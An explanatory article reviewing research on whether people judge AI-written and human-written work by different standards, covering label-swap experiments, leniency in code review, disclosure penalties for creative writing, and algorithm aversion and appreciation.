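# Bias in how people judge AI-written and human-written work

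## What a double standard is and how to measure it

People usually have some idea of who made the work they are judging. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a good deal of text and program code, so the maker is often a machine. Readers' beliefs about whether a person or a machine made a piece can change their verdict on it. A judge holds a double standard when they give two pieces of equal quality different verdicts because of their makers, and nothing known about the makers justifies the difference. People who work with generated text and code complain of a double standard, but they disagree about whether it favors human or AI work.

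Product Picnic's *AI can make mistakes*, a newsletter essay for designers, criticizes users for giving LLMs "unearned grace". It says that a colleague as unreliable as an LLM would lose their job, and that people who lose patience with a delivery team will happily reword a chatbot prompt over and over. Edy Silva complains of the reverse in Codeminer42's *The Double Standard Is Killing AI Adoption in Your Team*. Silva writes that developers scrutinize an AI agent's code and dismiss all of it because of a variable name, then approve colleagues' code that has no tests and takes three reads to understand.

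Both are impressions from working life. Neither writer showed two judges the same piece of work under different names, so either complaint could come from a real difference in the work. Both complaints could also be true, since a manager may be lenient where a programmer is severe, and the same programmer may criticize generated code in conversation but still approve it. Social scientists have terms for both directions. The sociological review *Double Standards for Competence* covers stricter requirements for people of lower status and also a "reverse" double standard, which is more lenient towards them. Psychologists who study advice speak of algorithm aversion, a preference for a person's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate, and of algorithm appreciation, giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm.

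Software is a convenient place to test the complaints, because software teams already make an explicit decision about each piece of work. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which shows the proposed change against the existing code. In a process called code review, colleagues read the request, comment, sometimes ask for revisions, and then approve or reject it. Approved changes are merged into the program. Catching bugs is only part of the purpose of code review. According to a 2018 study quoted in *More code review is bad* (2026), the person who introduced it at Google mainly wanted to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Reviews often fall short of that. In *Party of one for code review*, a programmer admits to having rubber-stamped colleagues' pull requests for lack of time, and says the habit began before AI sped everything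 up. So reviewers accept some flawed human work too, and the share of flawed AI work they accept means little without the same figure for human work.

### Preference, labels and checking

Preferring AI-written work on its merits is not a double standard. If a team approves more of its AI-written changes than its human-written ones, the AI-written changes may simply be better. When judges who don't know the source of a piece prefer the AI version, their preference is evidence about the work. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to choose between human and AI versions of three kinds of text. Without labels, the workers chose the AI version 51% of the time for rephrased encyclopedia paragraphs, 55% for news summaries and 51% for persuasive passages.

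The reviewers may instead be responding to the name on the work. An attribution label is a statement shown to a judge that a person or an AI made the work, whether or not that is true. Attribution bias is the difference in judgment that the label alone causes when the work stays the same. A drop in the rating of the work or its author caused by stating that someone used AI is usually called a disclosure penalty. LeadDev describes an experiment that found one for code.

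Or the reviewers may be reading less. In a comparison reported by Saarland University (2025), programmers working with an AI assistant were more likely than those working in human pairs to accept suggestions without evaluating them critically, assuming the code would work. One possible cause is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Another is volume. *Agentic Code Review* points out that an agent can produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. A reviewer might also skim that much code from a very fast human colleague, so this cause doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion of AI.

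### The label-swap experiment

A label-swap experiment separates the effect of the label from that of the work by showing the same work to some judges as human-made and to others as AI-made. In the fullest version, one group sees no labels, another sees correct labels, and a third sees the labels swapped between the human and AI work.

The blind group's results show how the works compare without labels. The gap between the blind and correctly labelled groups is the effect of honest disclosure, which matters to anyone deciding whether to label generated work. The gap between the correctly labelled and swapped groups is the attribution bias, because both groups judge the same pieces and only the labels differ. In the rephrasing task of Zhu and colleagues, the AI version won 51.2% of choices without labels, 35.2% when correctly labelled and 68.4% when labelled as human. Disclosure therefore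 lowered its share by 16 percentage points, and the attribution bias was about 33 points. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) calculates the bias the same way for literary style.

Blind readers were almost evenly split between the human and model paragraphs, but readers who saw correct labels chose the human paragraph 64.8% of the time. Without the blind group for comparison, that figure would look like good evidence that people write more readable paragraphs than models do.

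When judges choose between two texts, swapping the labels changes both at once, so the 33 points combine any penalty for "AI" with any bonus for "human", and the choices alone can't separate them. To measure the two effects separately, an experimenter has to have people judge one piece at a time and include a version with no label. Judges in a blind group may also still have AI in mind. Zhu and colleagues asked their blind group to guess which text was human before choosing, which prompted every judge to think about AI, though half the guesses were wrong for rephrased paragraphs. Haverals and Martin didn't mention AI in their blind group's instructions.

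Judges may also read more into a label than the experimenter intended. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label "AI-generated" made people believe news headlines less. The effect disappeared when participants were told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It remained when they were told that AI had picked the topic and written the whole article, and when they got no explanation, so readers had evidently been assuming full automation. The label "AI-assisted" on a pull request is just as open to interpretation, since it could cover anything from one completed line to a change that no person has read.

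### The leniency effect

The complaint about unearned grace is narrower than attribution bias in general, because it concerns flawed work and whether people let it through. The leniency effect measures that directly:

P(accept | flawed, labelled AI) − P(accept | flawed, labelled human)

Here P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that the work is". If reviewers accept 60% of a set of flawed changes under an AI label and 43% of the same changes under a human label, the leniency effect is 17 percentage points. A negative figure would mean that reviewers are harder on flawed work when it is labelled as AI-written. Silva's complaint is partly that reviewers reject decent code, so testing it also requires measuring the same difference for sound work.

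Research on AI advice uses a related measure that is easy to confuse with this one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance does not include a comparison with human advice. People who accept 60% of an AI's wrong answers might accept 43% or 75% of the same answers from a colleague, and only the 43% figure would show leniency towards machines.

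Average ratings cannot reveal the leniency effect, because they pool good work with bad. In an invented example, judges accept 85% of sound pieces and 45% of flawed ones under a human label, but 70% and 60% under an AI label. With equal numbers of sound and flawed pieces, the overall acceptance rate is 65% under both labels, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the 15-point leniency effect on flawed work and report no bias. An experiment that uses only competent work cannot measure leniency at all, because it contains no flaws to overlook.

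Research on stereotypes has revealed another weakness of ratings. People often praise relative to what they expected but make decisions on another basis. SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a study of a mixed softball team on which women got more cheers than men for hitting a single but were more likely to be benched. Similarly, "good" might mean "good for a machine", so people could rate a work highly and still reject it, or give it a low rating and accept it. A test of the leniency complaint therefore needs accept-or-reject decisions on work whose flaws the experimenter already knows.

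Altay and Gilardi ran a partial test using ratings. Each participant saw eight true and eight false headlines, so the researchers could check whether people judged false headlines more leniently when they were labeled as AI-generated. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points whether the headline was true or false, while a label reading "false" lowered them by 9.33 points. For headlines, at least, the AI label's effect on flawed work was the opposite of the leniency people complain about.

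### Threshold and sensitivity

A positive leniency effect could arise because judges demand less of AI work or because they examine it less well. Signal detection theory, a mathematical theory of decisions under uncertainty, helps distinguish these causes. In this theory, each pull request gives the judge an impression of how sound it is. Sound pull requests make better impressions on average than flawed ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells sound work from flawed work, and corresponds to the distance between the two averages. The acceptance threshold is how good the work must look before the judge accepts it.

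Sensitivity and the threshold are both calculated from two observed rates, the share of sound work accepted (H) and the share of flawed work accepted (F). Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A lower c means the judge accepts work more readily.

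All the figures in this table are invented. Each row with an AI label has the same leniency effect, 17 points.

| Case | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 80% | 43% | 1.02 | −0.33 |
| AI label, lower threshold | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| AI label, poorer checking | 66% | 60% | 0.16 | −0.33 |
| AI label, 30% approved unread | 86% | 60% | 0.83 | −0.67 |

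With the lower threshold, reviewers distinguish sound changes from flawed ones as well as they did under the human label, but they approve more of both. With poorer checking, the threshold stays the same but sensitivity falls almost to zero, so reviewers accept flawed changes almost as often as sound ones and reject a third of the sound ones. Lost attention would produce this second pattern. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* similarly predicts that people comparing photographs should become less sensitive if extra information draws their attention away from the faces.

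In the last row, reviewers approve three in ten AI-labelled changes without opening them and treat the other seven exactly as they would a colleague's. They check less but have the same idea of good code, yet most of the difference shows up in c, with a modest fall in d′. A lower measured threshold is therefore weak evidence that anyone has consciously relaxed a standard. To distinguish a relaxed standard from less checking, an experimenter also needs a record of behaviour, such as time spent on each change or which files the reviewer opened.

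People's thresholds can shift without a significant change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a stated theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with working alone, all three versions that included a recommendation lowered the threshold for saying a theme was present, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the scale of c. A study that reported only accuracy would have missed this shift. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not steady the threshold. The experiment does not test for a double standard, because it varied whether people received advice, not whose name was on a piece of work.

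Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for AI advice in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They look at cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's and measure how often the person follows the AI. They then separate the score lost by following it too often or too seldom overall from the score lost by following it in the wrong cases. This resolves an apparent contradiction in earlier studies, where teams that did worse than the AI alone seemed to rely on it too little, yet lost most of their score by accepting its mistakes. Those people had trouble choosing when to follow the AI, and urging them to trust it more or less would not have fixed that.

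To use these measures, an experimenter has to include sound work as well as flawed work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that gives credit only for catching errors rewards suspicion, and a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks. Small samples can also produce rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite; the usual correction is to add half a case to each count. The formulas also assume that impressions of sound and flawed work are equally spread out. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* warns that when they are not, a single pair of rates is not enough to determine sensitivity and bias, and researchers need graded ratings or several conditions that differ in bias.

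### When a different standard is justified

Treating two sources differently is sometimes reasonable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of AI-written changes and 15% of human-written changes are flawed, and that reviewers pass 40% of flawed changes and 90% of sound ones, whoever wrote them. Out of 1,000 AI-written changes, 120 flawed and 630 sound ones pass, so 16% of those that pass are flawed. Out of 1,000 human-written changes, 60 flawed and 765 sound ones pass, so about 7% of those that pass are flawed. Even though the reviewers treat both sources the same, an AI-written change that passes review is more than twice as likely to be flawed as a human-written one.

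A team could bring the AI figure down to 7% by raising the threshold for AI-written changes, but with sensitivity unchanged, reviewers would then pass only about 12% of flawed changes and 63% of sound ones. If they checked more carefully instead, they could reach the same figure while still passing 90% of sound changes, provided they cut the share of flawed changes they pass from 40% to about 16%. A higher flaw rate is therefore at least as good a reason to check AI-written changes more carefully as it is to raise the threshold for them.

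The harm from each kind of mistake also matters. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle to work or drive. A person who hates getting wet will drive at the first grey cloud, though they are no better at judging the weather than anyone else. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general rule that the best threshold depends on how common the thing sought is, how sensitive the judge is, and how the harms and benefits of the possible outcomes compare. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, then at the flaw rates above, a reviewer should require evidence about 2.4 times as strong to approve an AI-written change as to approve a colleague's.

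The rule can favour machines too. In a model of advice-taking, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that a general lean towards accepting AI advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt results when the person is more accurate. This makes every label-swap experiment harder to interpret. The work is identical under either label, so the label carries no information about its quality, but the judge does not know this and may be applying a sensible belief about how often machines and people make mistakes. The experiment can show that the label changed the verdict, but whether the change was unfair depends on actual flaw rates outside the laboratory, which differ by task and shift as models improve.

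Provenance, the record of who or what produced a piece of work, also matters for reasons largely unrelated to flaw rates. The essay *What Is Code Review For?* argues that an LLM does not learn from a reviewer's comments as a colleague does, so a reviewer who spots an error should add an automatic test for it and treat the generator more adversarially than a human partner. The programmer ezyang (2025) describes reviewing generated code full of needless defensive checks. Feeding the comments back to the AI would have fixed the code, but the person operating it did not agree that the checks were bad, and the review was meant to bring reviewer and operator to an agreement. Such reasons justify asking different questions about AI-written and human-written changes, but they do not justify a reviewer who finds a serious fault, understands its consequences, and approves it because an AI wrote it.

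## What an AI label does to judgments of writing

Most label experiments have used finished writing, such as stories, poems, news articles and policy arguments. Telling readers that an AI wrote a piece usually lowers their opinion of it, sometimes makes no difference, and seldom raises it. These results are evidence against the claim that people are generally lenient towards AI work. They are weaker evidence on whether people are lenient towards flawed AI work, because most researchers did not plant errors in the texts.

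### Queneau against GPT-4

Haverals and Martin ran a full label-swap experiment using thirty exercises from the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), in Barbara Wright's English translation. The book tells one trivial story ninety-nine times, each in a different style, such as a dream, a sonnet or Cockney dialect. In the story, a passenger boards a bus, argues with another passenger, and later gets fashion advice from a friend. The researchers had GPT-4 write a rival version of each exercise by giving it the plainest telling and a brief instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. They removed stray remarks to the user but otherwise left the output unchanged.

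They then showed 556 people five pairs of passages each and asked which passage in each pair better matched the named style. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Correct labels therefore reduced the AI passages' share by 7.5 percentage points, which turned a slight preference for them into a roughly even split. The attribution bias, measured as the difference between swapped and correct labels, was 13.7 points in favor of passages labelled as human. Thirteen AI models that judged the same pairs showed a bias of 34.3 points.

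The effect on the human judges was modest. Swapping the labels changed about one choice in seven, less than half the shift that Zhu and colleagues found for rephrased encyclopedia paragraphs. The effect also varied a good deal by style. The swap raised the AI version's share of choices by 33 percentage points for an exercise built on the sense of touch and by about 12 for Cockney, but lowered it by about 7 for science fiction. Only about thirty people judged each style under each set of labels, so the figures for single styles are rough.

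One label named Queneau and his translator, and the other named GPT-4, so some of the 13.7 points could be respect for a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin checked this by repeating the test with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with a label crediting an award-winning AI. The bias stayed about the same size, but they ran these checks only on AI judges, so it is unknown how much Queneau's name mattered to people.

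Labels also seem to have helped people decide faster. The blind group took 115.7 seconds to reach a verdict, and the groups with labels took about 90. Readers who are told who wrote a passage may feel less need to read it closely. But everyone in the labelled groups saw one human label and one AI label, so the timings can't show whether people read supposed AI work less carefully than supposed human work.

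### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

Manav Raj, Justin M. Berg and Rob Seamans ran a much larger project of sixteen experiments, with 27,491 participants in all, between March 2023 and June 2024. They published it as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, and Dolan (2026) describes it in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. A famous name can't explain the results, because the human label usually didn't name a specific person.

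Each participant read a poem or a piece of short fiction, usually one that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. Half were told the truth, and the other half were told that a person had written it. That person was "a poet" in the first experiment and a participant in a previous study in the later ones. Readers then rated the piece, at first for quality, creativity and enjoyment, and later for general appeal.

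The AI label lowered ratings in most of the experiments. The researchers then spent much of the project looking for conditions that would shrink or remove the penalty.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | 1,342 and 2,753 | No consistent change |
| Poetry or prose, and emotional tone | 2,755 | No reliable change |
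| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | 2,739 and 3,510 | Smaller for aliens in the first experiment, but not in the second |
| Asking for a judgment of artistry or of objective quality | 3,590 | No change |
| Having people read about AI's abilities | 1,526 | No change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | 864, 909 and 908 | Larger in the first experiment, unchanged in the other two |
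| Saying that a person wrote the piece with AI | 856, 665 and 1,572 | About the same as for AI alone |

Each failed remedy was based on a possible explanation for the bias. If readers marked AI stories down because they thought machines couldn't feel, an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities should have helped. If they did so because they were reading for pleasure, an instruction to judge coherence and objective quality should have helped. Neither helped. Two further experiments tested whether the label gave people both more good and more bad impressions of the same piece. It didn't, and ratings of appeal fell.

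The last experiment tested whether the AI label had been especially damaging because ChatGPT's stories sounded artificial. The researchers replaced them with five winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition. Saying that an AI had written these stories still lowered their appeal by 0.393 points on the rating scale, and saying that a person had written them using an AI lowered it by almost the same amount, 0.390.

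That seems to conflict with Altay and Gilardi's work on headlines, where the penalty disappeared once readers learned that AI had only polished the text or drafted it. But their labels specified a small role for AI, whereas "using an AI model" leaves its role open. Readers of the stories may have assumed that the AI did most of the writing. It's also possible that people care about the origin of every sentence in a story but not in a headline. Nobody has compared stories and headlines using the same descriptions of AI's role.

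The penalty varied across the project's experiments. In the experiment on poetry and prose, with 2,755 people, the label lowered only enjoyment and had no significant effect on baseline ratings of creativity or quality. In one of the experiments on humanizing the AI, the plain AI label did not significantly lower appeal. The participants came from a single online platform whose users, Dolan notes, tend to be fairly comfortable with technology. If that skews the results, it probably makes the penalty look smaller than it would be among the general public.

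### Stories that readers like better until they see the label

Readers can prefer AI-written stories and still rate a story lower when it is labeled as AI-written. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found both effects in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Each story came with an authorship label that was sometimes false.

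Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They also rated stories higher when these were labelled as human-written, whoever had written them. These two effects oppose each other when labels are accurate, but an AI story labelled as human benefits from both. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed a person had written.

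The first result reflects how readers responded to the stories rather than leniency towards AI, and they became harder on AI once they thought about the author. The same pattern appears in the Queneau experiment, where the blind group leaned slightly towards GPT-4. Haverals and Martin also cite a 2024 experiment in which readers who did not know the source preferred AI-generated poems to the work of acclaimed poets. These are mostly the preferences of ordinary readers. Literary experts who compare models with professional writers have tended to prefer the professionals, so a high blind rating from the public doesn't settle which text is better.

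In two further experiments in the Villanova study, researchers gave 905 people a pair of stories on the same theme and asked them to pick the human-written one. Participants chose correctly about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Experience with AI helped, but familiarity with fiction didn't. Since most readers can't recognize AI fiction by reading it, the penalty depends on their being told where the story came from or suspecting AI, rightly or wrongly.

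The penalty for an AI label may also depend on the reader's attitude to AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that people with more favorable views of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI-generated than skeptics did. A manager who is enthusiastic about AI might therefore mark down AI-labelled work only a little. The finding only compares enthusiasts with skeptics, so it doesn't show that enthusiasts prefer AI work to human work. Raj, Berg and Seamans looked for readers who didn't show the penalty and found no consistent difference by demographic group or familiarity with AI tools.

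### Trust in the person who used AI

Disclosing AI use can also change what people think of the author. In thirteen experiments published in 2025 as *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann asked people how far they would trust various professionals and organizations, including professors, supervisors, analysts, designers and investment funds. Some of these disclosed that they had used AI in their work, and in all thirteen experiments people trusted them less than those who did not disclose it.

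Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in a proper and accepted way. A student may accept that software can grade an essay and still feel that grading is the professor's job. Trust still fell when the researchers reworded the disclosure or presented it as mandatory instead of voluntary. People who liked technology or thought AI was accurate lost less trust in the discloser, but still lost some. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it, so people who use AI must choose between a certain small loss of trust and the risk of a larger one.

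This penalty is different from a stricter standard for the work. A client can accept a design but think less of the designer, or send it back without losing trust in them. In code review, the two judgments often involve the same colleague, because whoever submits an AI-written pull request must also answer questions about it. An experiment that measures only trust in that person can't show whether reviewers will approve the change.

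### When the label makes no difference

The clearest null result comes from a study of persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author. The messages moved people's support for the policies by nearly ten percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change the size of that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

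More than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it, so people had not simply overlooked the labels. The wording may have mattered, because both labels credited an expert. In the Queneau experiment, only the human label came with a reputation, and in everyday life "an AI wrote this" doesn't imply expertise. The null result makes a large effect unlikely for short policy arguments, but it can't rule out a small one. It also gives no evidence that people are more lenient toward AI writing, since arguments labeled as AI-written were no more persuasive than those labeled as human-written.

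People were also willing to pay as much to finish a story labelled as AI-generated as one labelled as human-written. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story with one of the two labels, stopped them halfway through to ask for ratings, and then let them spend some of their study payment to read the rest. Yet those given the AI label found the story less authentic and less evocative, and 40% of participants said they would pay less for an AI-generated work, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025).

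People made that decision after reading half the story, when they presumably wanted to know the ending. The label might matter more to someone choosing a book in a shop. Raj, Berg and Seamans tested a decision closer to that one, asking 864 people whether they would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample. The label made no difference, but the plain AI label also did not lower ratings in this experiment, so the result adds little evidence.

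*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) suggests that the gap between labels may arise because a human label raises ratings, rather than because an AI label lowers them. The experiment used persuasive content from human experts, from ChatGPT-4 and from the two in combination. Readers rated texts higher when told that a human expert had written them than when told nothing, but telling them that AI was involved did not lower the ratings. Most of the other experiments can't test this explanation. Raj, Berg and Seamans, for instance, had no unlabelled group. If the explanation is right, adding an AI label to anonymous text would not lower its ratings, and a team that hid all names would mainly remove an advantage from its human authors.

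That experiment dates from the first year of ChatGPT, when few people had much experience of AI writing. Even earlier, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) measured how absorbed readers became in a story. In experiments with 325 and 489 people, an AI label reduced absorption in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction. One explanation is that a machine seems a more natural author for a story about machines and distant planets. Later evidence for such an exception is patchy. Alien characters reduced the penalty in only one of the two experiments by Raj and his colleagues, and the science fiction result in the Queneau experiment comes from only about sixty people.

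In 2024 Haoran Chu and a colleague swapped the labels on a human-written story and a ChatGPT version of it. Readers rated either version lower when they thought AI had written it (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, 2024). The models in all these experiments are well behind current ones. This matters less for label effects than for comparisons between human and AI texts, because label effects depend on what readers believe about AI. However, those beliefs may also be changing, and the longest series of experiments ended in mid-2024.

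### Authenticity and the question people are asked

An AI label can bias readers against factual writing as well as creative writing, but the size of the effect varies. Zhu and colleagues found one of the largest biases, about 33 points, with paragraphs from an encyclopedia. Haverals and Martin cite experiments on journalism and science communication in which readers found identical articles less competent and less trustworthy when they were labeled as machine-written. Altay and Gilardi found a small penalty for news headlines. For policy messages, the label had no effect.

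Part of this variation probably comes from how researchers ask for judgments. When people must choose between two nearly equal texts, a slight preference for human authors can decide the choice. If many people share that preference, the results can shift by tens of percentage points. Zhu's task was very open to this effect because blind readers found its rephrased paragraphs about equal. If the same people rated one text alone, they might lower the score of an AI-labeled text by only a fraction of a point. The 33-point difference in Zhu's task therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.39-point difference for the award-winning stories, and it may not reflect a stronger preference.

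It also matters whether an experiment measures people's opinions of a text or the text's effect on them. The penalties appear mostly in opinions about quality, appeal and trustworthiness. In the policy experiment and in Abel and Johnson's, the label made no difference to how much people changed their minds or how much money they spent. This is only a tendency, because the policy experiment also asked for opinions about accuracy and found no difference. Still, it suggests that reviewers may think less of AI-written work without rejecting it, so the experiments on labelled code have to be judged on what reviewers did with the code.

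For creative writing, the best-supported explanation of the penalty is authenticity, roughly the sense that a piece is a genuine expression of its author. Raj, Berg and Seamans measured it in several experiments. Each time, the AI label made the writing seem less authentic, and once they controlled for authenticity, the label had no significant effect of its own. Whether readers felt that AI threatened their identity as humans did not explain the penalty. In other experiments, which did not all measure authenticity, ratings varied with how much effort readers thought had gone into the piece, or how well they thought its author understood human feelings.

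These measures share a weakness, which is that readers rated authenticity and appeal in the same sitting, after seeing the label. Someone who disliked a story because an AI wrote it could easily go on to call it inauthentic, so the low authenticity score would be a result of the dislike rather than its cause. A stronger test would change how authentic a text seems while keeping the AI label the same. The attempts to humanize the AI come close to this. They didn't reduce the penalty, but they may also have failed to make the writing seem more authentic.

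If concern about authenticity causes the penalty, it should be weakest where readers don't want self-expression from the author. That fits the results for policy messages, which readers can judge on the arguments, but fits those for encyclopedia paragraphs poorly, unless the side-by-side format explains them. Findings about fiction would also transfer poorly to program code, which people value mainly because it works. However, readers who were told to judge stories on coherence penalized the AI label as much as those who were told to judge them on artistry, so a feeling about the author can evidently affect judgments that have nothing to do with expression.

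### The one exercise with a checkable fault

Style has no right answer, so the Queneau experiment mostly can't show whether people overlook mistakes. One of its thirty exercises is an exception because anyone can check it for mistakes. It is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation contorts some phrasing to avoid the letter entirely, but GPT-4's version uses it nine times.

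When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's faulty version as the better lipogram. When it carried Queneau's name, 6 of 33 did. People were therefore about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the faulty text when it was labeled as AI-written. The AI judges did the opposite, choosing it more often under the human label.

This is weak evidence of leniency. With groups so small, a gap of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in fifteen, so a couple of such gaps would be expected across thirty exercises. Most people in both groups chose the correct version, which Haverals and Martin interpret as a sign that human judges held to the rule regardless of the labels. The swap also changed the name on the correct version. Some people may have found a flawless lipogram more believable from a computer, which would raise the correct version's share without any change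 in their tolerance for the faulty one. The researchers did not ask people for their reasons, so there is no way to tell whether those who picked GPT-4's version forgave the nine e's or never noticed them.

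## Whether machine errors are forgiven more than human ones

Most of the texts in the labelling experiments had no known faults. In other experiments, people watch a forecaster get things wrong, read about a harmful mistake, or come across claims the researchers know to be false. People abandon an algorithm more readily than a person after seeing errors, but they blame the algorithm less and judge the company that used it less harshly. These results seem contradictory partly because "forgive" can refer to blame, trust or continued use. Someone can feel no anger at a tool and still refuse to use it again, or keep using it while thinking it unreliable.

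### Seeing a forecaster make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react when they see a statistical model make errors. In the first, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well that person had done in the program, as a percentile of the class. The applicants were real past students whose results the researchers knew. A statistical model also made forecasts from the same facts.

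One group practised on 15 applicants and saw how far off their forecasts were. Another watched the model forecast 15 applicants and saw how far off it was. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, and the choice applied to all ten. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

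Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who hadn't, while seeing their own mistakes didn't make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. The pattern held when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, where human errors were about twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Of the people who watched both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four experiments with that comparison the difference could have been due to chance.

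Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person. In the admissions task, average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched the model make them. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also checked whether people wanted a perfect forecast and thought only a human could make one, but people thought the model more likely than a person to be exactly right. In the largest airline experiment, among those who rated the model closer to perfect than themselves, 63% chose it if they hadn't watched it forecast and 55% if they had.

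Some of the lost confidence was justified. People who had seen no results guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time and that they themselves would do so 37% of the time. Those who had seen the model's forecasts estimated 28% for the model, and those who had practised estimated 27% for themselves. Judging by the bonuses, the true figures were about 18% and 14%. People had expected far too much of both forecasters, especially the model, and they still overrated the model after seeing its results. Their mistake was to respond by choosing the less accurate forecaster.

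Participants may have judged the human more favorably because they expected the human to improve. In the later experiments, they rated people better than the model at learning from mistakes and at getting better with practice. However, the researchers gave no feedback in the paid rounds, so people had little chance to do either.

The model's errors and the human's differed in size in these experiments, so people did not see the same mistake under two labels. Prahl and Van Swol made a stricter comparison in a 2017 experiment, described in *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021). People made 14 forecasts about hospital operations, such as how long surgery would take, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone got the same bad advice. Afterwards, people advised by a computer reduced their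 use of the advice more than people advised by a person did.

### Advice from an algorithm that has not yet erred

Before people have seen a mistake, they often favor the algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured this with identical advice under two labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The advice was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully credit it either to other people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses. They then calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

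weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The average was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

The gap was similar when people forecast where songs would place in the charts (0.37 and 0.21) and how one stranger would rate another as a date (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

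These results fit the experiments on aversion better than they seem to. Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without first showing anyone a forecaster's results. 88% of people chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. In the original experiments, people who had seen no results also preferred the model or were indifferent. A person can therefore think highly of an algorithm at first and quickly abandon it after seeing it make errors. The gap between 88% and 66% also suggests that some apparent dislike of algorithms is attachment to one's own judgment.

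Experts may not share the preference. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an algorithm. Those given the algorithm's advice forecast less accurately than ordinary participants given the same advice. Programmers who review code are also experts, so they may behave more like these professionals than like the public.

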